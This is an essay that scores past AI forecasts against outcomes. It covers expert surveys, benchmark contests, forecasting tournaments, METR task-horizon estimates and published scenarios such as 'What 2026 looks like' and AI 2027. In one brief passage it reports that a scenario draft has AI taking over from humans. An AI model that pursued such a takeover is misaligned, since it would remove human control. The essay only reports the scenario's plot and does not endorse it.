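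The survey's biggest errors were on the two mathematics milestones. The experts gave the Putnam milestone only a 10% chance of being met by 2031, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported its model's score in November 2025. The questions had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen some of the answers, but its margin over the best student is large. The theorem milestone is harder to settle. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites OpenAI's release, which is too recent for journals to have judged. The milestone also requires the program to routinely come up with its own theorems. Even if that takes another ten years, it will have happened 30 years before the date by which the experts gave it an even chance.

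This changes the assessment from 2023, when about as many milestones had come early as late. The experts now appear far too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry.

Newer surveys have added harder tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that passes for a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Systems that write and run software with little supervision can already do much of the website and fine-tuning tasks. According to Computerworld, respondents gave 35 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. Because so many tasks were expected within the same decade, checking the forecasts later will reveal a lot about whether respondents were too optimistic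 overall, but less about whether they could tell easy tasks from difficult ones.

### Who answers

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest survey did not reply, and their opinions may differ from those of the people who did. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, argued that many researchers don't worry much about AI's dangers and may have ignored the invitation. This matters most for the questions about risk, where the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. It could also affect the forecast dates for human-level AI, if people who expect it soon are keener to talk about it.

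The 2023 survey checked for this and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This suggests that the people who replied resembled those who didn't in the characteristics that could be observed without a reply. Their opinions may still have differed, since there is no record of what the people who didn't reply thought.

The choice of whom to invite also biases the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its list. These employees see the newest models first and have the most to gain from high expectations. Including more of them would probably make the predicted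 dates earlier, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Order, dates and forecasting skill

One common view is that researchers know which problems are close to being solved but can't say when they will be. This is plausible, because specialists know which methods work and which tasks nobody knows how to approach, while dates also depend on many other things, including funding and the price of computing. Some abilities also appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which language models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. An expert who knew that addition would be solved next might still have been wrong about the date by years.

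The 2016 milestones give this view only limited support. The experts expected AI to fold laundry 45 years before it proved publishable theorems, but the theorems may well have come first. In 1998 Moravec had placed hand-eye coordination among the last human skills that machines would match, which seems a better guide to the order than the survey 18 years later. The experts did better within a single field. They expected AI to succeed at the Putnam contest before research mathematics, and that seems to have happened. This is roughly what we would expect if researchers can judge which of two similar problems is harder but have trouble comparing tasks as different as mathematics and folding laundry.

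The dates predicted by surveyed researchers were accurate on average over the first five or six years, because errors in different fields cancelled out. That average is of little use to someone who needs a date for one capability. Human-level AI is a single event, so there are no other errors to offset a mistake in its predicted date.

Critics add that AI researchers have no training in forecasting. The researchers who ran the survey accept this, and write that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*). The contradictory dates for tasks and occupations support the criticism, since a practised forecaster would probably notice that one implies the other. The philosopher Émile Torres told journalists that such polls have a poor track record. An article in Breezy Scroll supports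 this with research from 2012 which found that experts did no better than the public. That research appears to be Armstrong and Sotala's comparison, which rested on a misread spreadsheet.

A fair test would have required trained forecasters to answer the same 32 questions in 2016, but Levermore had no such answers. Training may not shift the predicted dates in the direction critics expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists with a record of accurate forecasts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the date the experts gave.

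## Expert panels, tournaments and yearly question sets

Some of the 2016 survey's milestones, such as a robot folding laundry, are hard to grade because people can disagree about whether the machine does the task well enough. Since 2021 several organisations have asked narrower questions, such as how high the best AI system will score on a particular test by a given date. The test is usually a benchmark, a set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Participants include AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

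### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH, which the group had created, contains problems from mathematics competitions. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether programs could understand short videos and recognise images that someone had altered to fool them. Professional forecasters competed on the platform Hypermind for $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their first forecasts with the results:

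| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters predicted just over 50% for 2025. Models reached about that score three years early.

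Google published its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day the first round closed. The record until then had been about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Checking a forecast on a single date is a poor test when progress comes in jumps. Timing does not explain the forecasters' error on MMLU, however.

Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would exceed the score AI reached in 2022. Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He based this on his own surprise and one person's remark that MATH was pointless because it was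 far too hard for AI, and he had no recorded predictions to support it.

Forecasts for the following year were much better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded predictions he had published in July 2022. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was moderately above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two already published methods would give 74.2%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

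Two benchmarks are too few to rank forecasters reliably, but the results suggest that people who had just seen a big jump could adjust to it. The contest's rules also affected which scores counted. In August 2023, after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. That score would not have counted earlier either, because the contest did not allow calculators, although anyone using the model for mathematics could have let it run code.

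### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the Institute scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

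| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts did better on all four, though some of their advantage may have come from following the news. Steinhardt points out that in the first stage the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had reached 50% around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

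Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the low AI forecasts don't seem to come from a general habit of doubting new technology.

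Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where both rules do well. Assuming no change would have worked badly for MATH, but extrapolation had worked earlier for chess. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the best programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake Kasparov in 1997.

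### Scoring the olympiad forecast

The olympiad is a contest for school students. AI systems were not official contestants in 2025, so a strict grader might have asked for an actual medal, but the Institute accepted a gold-level score. The outcome is therefore 1, and the Brier penalties on the 0-to-1 version are:

- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835
- Anyone who said 50%: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

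If no AI system had reached gold level, the penalties would have been about 0.0005, 0.007 and 0.25. The superforecasters would have narrowly won, and few people would have remembered the question.

The two groups have similar Brier scores, even though the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Their logarithmic scores differ more. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is again better. The superforecasters score 3.77, the experts 2.45 and a 50% forecast 0.69. Neither measure is the correct one, but the logarithmic score better distinguishes someone who thought an event was unlikely from someone who almost ruled it out.

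One bad miss doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. If someone gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events, about one of them should happen. This is a weaker defence of the superforecasters, because the other three AI results surprised them too. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts. But a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at exams too, so the results were not independent, and the superforecasters probably made one large mistake about the pace of progress rather than four separate ones.

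Metaculus has a stricter version of the question, open since 2021, in which the winning system must be open-source. In early 2025 the median answer was 7 April 2026. By October it had slipped two months to 12 June 2026, even though closed systems had reached gold level in the meantime. Only two people had joined the 284 earlier forecasters, and a quarter of the probability was on dates before mid-March 2025, so many of the forecasts were probably out of date. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported a gold-level score with a model that anyone could download. It is less clear whether that counts, because the problems had been public for four months.

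### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. It attracted 421 forecasters, mainly through social media and its newsletter. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

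| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
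| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While people were answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch, the median before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median afterwards about 10% too high, so the two errors largely cancelled out. The 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement, and the highest score Epoch got when it tested o3 was 18.7%.

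The Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some participants had not extrapolated earlier scores. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make their models look dangerous.

The forecasters' biggest error was on the companies' revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The old figure therefore explains part of the error, but the forecasters also expected much slower growth.

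People made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected about one American in 50 to name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, but only about one in 160 did. Some had predicted that job losses or fear of AI would cause a sudden jump. The poll category includes all technology, so even the small rise may not be entirely due to concern about AI.

Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier penalty is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so the questions partly tested how well participants could predict the company's decisions. OpenAI dropped a fourth category,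 persuasion, before anyone could score it.

Many participants gave 80% intervals, meaning ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions was about 77%, so the group wasn't greatly overconfident overall.

A good score on near-term questions is weak evidence of who is right about the long run. Participants who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy was almost unrelated to participants' estimates of the risk of human extinction.

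### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects monthly forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, whom the Institute chose from two programmes that had measured their accuracy (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or later. For example, the median expert forecast is that AI will use 7% of US electricity by 2030.

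One of the first large surprises came on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

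That conclusion rests on a test of only 15 problems, as a commenter on the Institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them (33%). The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in all. GPT-5.2's score is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question also asks for the best score by any model on changing sets of problems, so lucky results are more likely to count than unlucky ones. The experts' 2026 forecast was clearly too low under the question's rules, but it is uncertain how much they had underestimated AI's programming ability.

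LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts of real events. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In July 2026 the Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This falls short of beating them, but it suggests that all three dates may be too late.

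The superforecasters last answered in 2024, and the AI systems have faced different questions since then, which weakens the comparison. The Institute adjusts for difficulty, but it says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, adds that many systems take the test every two weeks, so one might eventually win by chance. The company has an interest in saying so, but the objection is sound. *FutureEval spring results* reports that ten professional forecasters still beat the best bots in a Metaculus tournament that spring. That tournament is a better comparison of people with machines because both answered the same 99 questions.

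Another LEAP question nearly resolved early. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, and experts gave a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. The wording made the question easy to score but excluded an event that many people would consider just as important.

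### Forecasts of the task horizon

Forecasters now often try to predict METR's task horizon. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest task, in human working time, that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was then 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Institute noted that this was already within the range of the median forecasts. If the record rises by more than 18 minutes by the end of the year, the experts' median will have been too low.

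Forecasters made similar mistakes about time horizons measured at a 50% success rate. In *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), a small prediction market, traders gave about a 15% chance that the best time horizon would be 16 hours or more, and their median was around nine hours. METR has since estimated that Mythos has a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The market covers only models released by the end of August 2026, so its result depends on whether a preview counts as a release.

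Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and came third in the AI Digest survey, had a similar experience. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five at the time. By February, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In her post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she says her forecast already feels much too conservative and now guesses more than 100 hours.

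Cotra's revision is more a judgement than a measurement. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, so the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra may well prove too cautious, but nobody will know by how much unless METR finds enough longer tasks.

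Cotra also forecast that Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. By September it had reached 167, rising at close to the steady pace of about 15 points a year that she had assumed. She based her forecasts for the index and the horizon on much the same evidence about the same models, so how surprising this year's progress seems depends partly on which measure is used.

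Some people have also expected the horizon to grow faster than it did. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a path of very fast progress on which models would have reached a horizon of eight hours by the summer of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but this was still much slower than on that path. The first model METR put above eight hours came about half a year later.

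### Current dates for human-level AI

LEAP defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median forecast for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

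People often quote 2050 without the condition, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability must reach 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

The AI Digest participants' median forecast was 2030 for a more demanding target, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, apparently including physical work. A stricter definition should produce a later date, so theirs is 20 years or more earlier because the groups disagree, not because the definitions differ. AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave 2042 for the same target.

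On some questions, superforecasters have also gone from expecting slower AI progress than experts to expecting faster progress. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In late 2025 the Institute still found that when the two groups disagreed, experts usually expected more progress. By the following spring, superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier than experts'. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had, though from a lower starting point.

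### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

The evidence that forecasters guessed too low is strongest for language models' scores in mathematics and exams between 2021 and 2025, and for AI companies' revenue. It is much weaker elsewhere. Forecasters overestimated how well AI would recognise altered images and fix software, and how concerned the public would be about technology. Specialists have also guessed too high. The analyst who wrote Epoch's review predicted in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, which was almost ten percentage points too high.

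The size of the errors exaggerates the pattern. These questions are usually about the best score so far, which can't go down. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most 5.8 percentage points but too low by as much as 87.3. Even sensible forecasts will therefore have their largest errors on the low side. A fairer check is how often results were above the median forecast, which should happen about half the time.

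Steinhardt's first round, the four AI results in the tournament, the seven numerical AI Digest questions and LiveCodeBench Pro make 16 cases. In 13 of them, the result was higher or earlier than the median forecast. If each case were an independent coin toss, a count that high would occur about 1% of the time. But many of the questions measured the same improvement in the same models, and in two cases the forecast was almost exactly right. The count is therefore evidence that forecasters tended to underestimate AI, but weaker evidence than the 1% figure implies.

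Faulty benchmarks can make forecasters look too optimistic or too pessimistic. Epoch doubted that errors in SWE-bench Verified explained why scores fell short of the 88% forecast, since it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In February 2026, however, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct answers. These faults may explain much of the shortfall, though they don't strictly limit scores to 84%, since 87% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores.

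The other benchmarks have problems too. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the close match between 40% and 40.7% is weaker evidence than it seemed. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in mid-2025, so by the end of the year it was no longer the test whose scores forecasters had predicted. The RE-Bench result came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. The revenue forecast has none of these problems, and it was too low by nearly half, even though the people who made it expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

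## Published scenarios and personal scorecards

Some forecasters publish a scenario, a connected story of how they expect events to unfold. Others publish lists of dated predictions and grade the results themselves. These forecasts cover topics that tournaments rarely include, such as how companies, governments and the public will react to AI. They are harder to score than a benchmark question, whose answer is one number on one date, because someone has to decide which sentences count as predictions and what would make each one true.

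A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario makes 35 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that they all come true is about 1 in 2,500. Graders therefore look at the share of claims that came true, or at whether events are moving in the direction and at the speed the scenario described.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In August 2021, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a year-by-year history of 2022 to 2026, building each year on the events he had imagined for the years before. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Collier went through the story with him to see how it had held up.

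| Year | Main claims in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| 2023 | Hype becomes "insane", and revenue covers the cost of training within about a year | Both happened, in Collier's view |
| 2024 | Hype fades, new factories ease the chip shortage, the US and China fight over chips, and AI propaganda spreads | The shortage got worse, US chip restrictions had begun in 2022, and propaganda had much less effect than predicted |
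| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts, and companies let models run longer instead of making them bigger | A Diplomacy program did well in 2022, and the change in approach came roughly on time |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful work, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and the internet splits into political territories | Assistants arrived and chatbots had even more users, but the internet did not split up in this way |

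Kokotajlo's most impressive prediction was that people would use models in "bureaucracies", in which a model writes notes to itself and several copies divide up a task and check one another's work. Companies now sell AI agents that work in much this way. He got part of the method wrong, because he expected developers to produce these agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they used mathematics, programming and web research problems instead.

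He also thought assistants would play video games with their users. He told Collier he hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process a game's images, or how little extra revenue the feature would bring in.

The story's biggest error was about propaganda. It predicted that by 2026 political groups would build separate sets of online services, each with its own AI censorship and persuasion. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that AI could be affecting public opinion as much as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Even if that is true, the prediction was still wrong, because separate email providers and payment systems for each political camp would have been easy to notice.

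An outside grader had already checked the first three years. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) contains verdicts on 35 claims:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, contain an addition error. The share of claims that were entirely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Predictions are normally less accurate for years further ahead, and in a scenario each year's mistakes also carry over into the next.

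The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on his next scenario. One of the claims the grader found most impressive was that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, but Collier told Kokotajlo that some companies had done so, and Kokotajlo agreed.

The story also stops just before its boldest claims. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over from humans in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he published the earlier years first because he found the takeover hard to write. He thought many readers who expected AI to take decades had found the story about right without noticing where it was heading. So the good score for 2022 to 2024 is evidence that he understood how chatbots would develop into agents, but it doesn't test his forecast of what agents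 would lead to.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its programming and then builds superintelligence, AI far better than people at everything, during 2027. The writers said they were aiming for accuracy, but 2027 was only their single most likely year. Their median dates were later, so they thought the real events would more likely than not come later than in the scenario.

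In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. If such AI arrives in 2030, the scenario will have been about three years too early and Lifland's forecast will have been right.

The scenario contains enough numbers to measure how far behind or ahead of it the world is. The measure its creators use is a pace:

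pace = months of scenario progress covered ÷ months that have passed

For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's fictional company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so OpenAI's valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, founded by Kokotajlo, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The graders sorted their measures into categories and combined the category scores, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Treating each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on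 pace and which they considered less informative than what the models could do.

That is a reasonable argument, and they published both results, but the choice between them changes the predicted dates considerably. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, those events would start in about April 2028 at 58% and about May 2027 at 84%.

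The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified scores were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. The graders thought the leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario put the leader three to nine months ahead.

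The length of programming task that models could do with 80% reliability was growing at 1.04 times the pace that the team's 2025 model predicted, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The first figure is a better test of their reasoning, but the second is a fairer grade for the published forecast because the graph is what readers saw in 2025.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, someone involved in the grading explained that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The speed-up did increase during 2025, but most of that increase only made up for the scenario's starting figure being too high. A low score can therefore mean that progress was slow or that the forecasters misjudged the starting point.

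In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the overall pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%. The update says the team had also changed some of its measures, dropping its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025, and scoring AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Removing the old benchmark results was reasonable because they are weak evidence of progress in 2026. But they included the bad miss on SWE-bench, so the higher figure isn't by itself proof that AI had sped up.

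The same reviewers acknowledged failures in the story as well as the numbers. In the scenario, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the reviewers found no sign of this. They also doubted that leading American companies were secure against criminal hackers and insiders, as the scenario had predicted. The scenario's largest numerical error was in its prediction for a poll of how much the public cares about AI.

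A harder test of the team's 2025 model comes at the end of 2026, when the model implies that AI should complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks (120 hours) with 80% reliability. METR's May estimate was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of December. METR may not have enough long tasks to tell whether it did.

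### How the dates have moved

After the scenario came out, the team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

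Kokotajlo had based the August forecast on three extrapolations, using company revenue, task length and how much AI speeds up programmers. He found it striking that all three gave almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The team admitted that it might have chosen its inputs with a subconscious bias towards its existing views.

The forecast held up for less than three months. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times being plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They calculated that, on this measure, the world was five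 months ahead of AI 2027.

All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. The team used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but some assumed METR's figure and others extrapolated from Anthropic's reports about its own work. If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also moved his forecast earlier after the METR report, but he puts the chance of such a system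 in 2027 at a little under 50%.

The forecast will be hard to grade because it applies only if there is no slowdown. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and the companies have paused some of their training, the forecasters can reasonably say that their condition wasn't met. They would need to specify in advance how much of a pause counts as a slowdown.

### Sceptics with dates

People who expect slow progress have also published predictions, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has done so for longer than most. He ran the AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *My Dated Predictions*, posted on 1 January 2018, he gave dates for developments in robotics and AI, driverless cars, and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050.

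Brooks labels many predictions "no earlier than" a year and others "by" a year. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before that year. He said that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. That prediction cannot be confirmed until 2048, but it is still useful because such a robot in 2035 would prove it wrong.

Another of Brooks's predictions shows how much wording can help a forecaster's score. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, was over. In January 2021 he counted this as correct because some outlets, including *The Economist*, had accepted that deep learning was oversold. He may have been right about the press, but anyone who took this as a forecast about the technology would have been badly misled.

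Brooks also predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he decided that it had arrived with ChatGPT and similar models. His timing was excellent, but these models are deep learning models, so a strict grader would say that the advance came from the approach he expected the field to move beyond. In January 2026 he added new ten-year predictions, including that robot hands would still be far behind human hands after 2036.

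Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, is best known for writing in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a claim that can't be scored because he gave no date or measure. Some of his later predictions are much more specific. *2025 in AI predictions* includes his claim that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level discovery.

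Nobody demonstrated such a system in time, so Marcus appears to have been right. His prediction was fairly safe, though, because a system that couldn't produce a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay or the Nobel-level discovery would have had to manage five of the other seven tasks within a year. Marcus also correctly ruled out artificial general intelligence in 2025. He suggested that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall that year, but OpenAI's rose by two-thirds between April and October.

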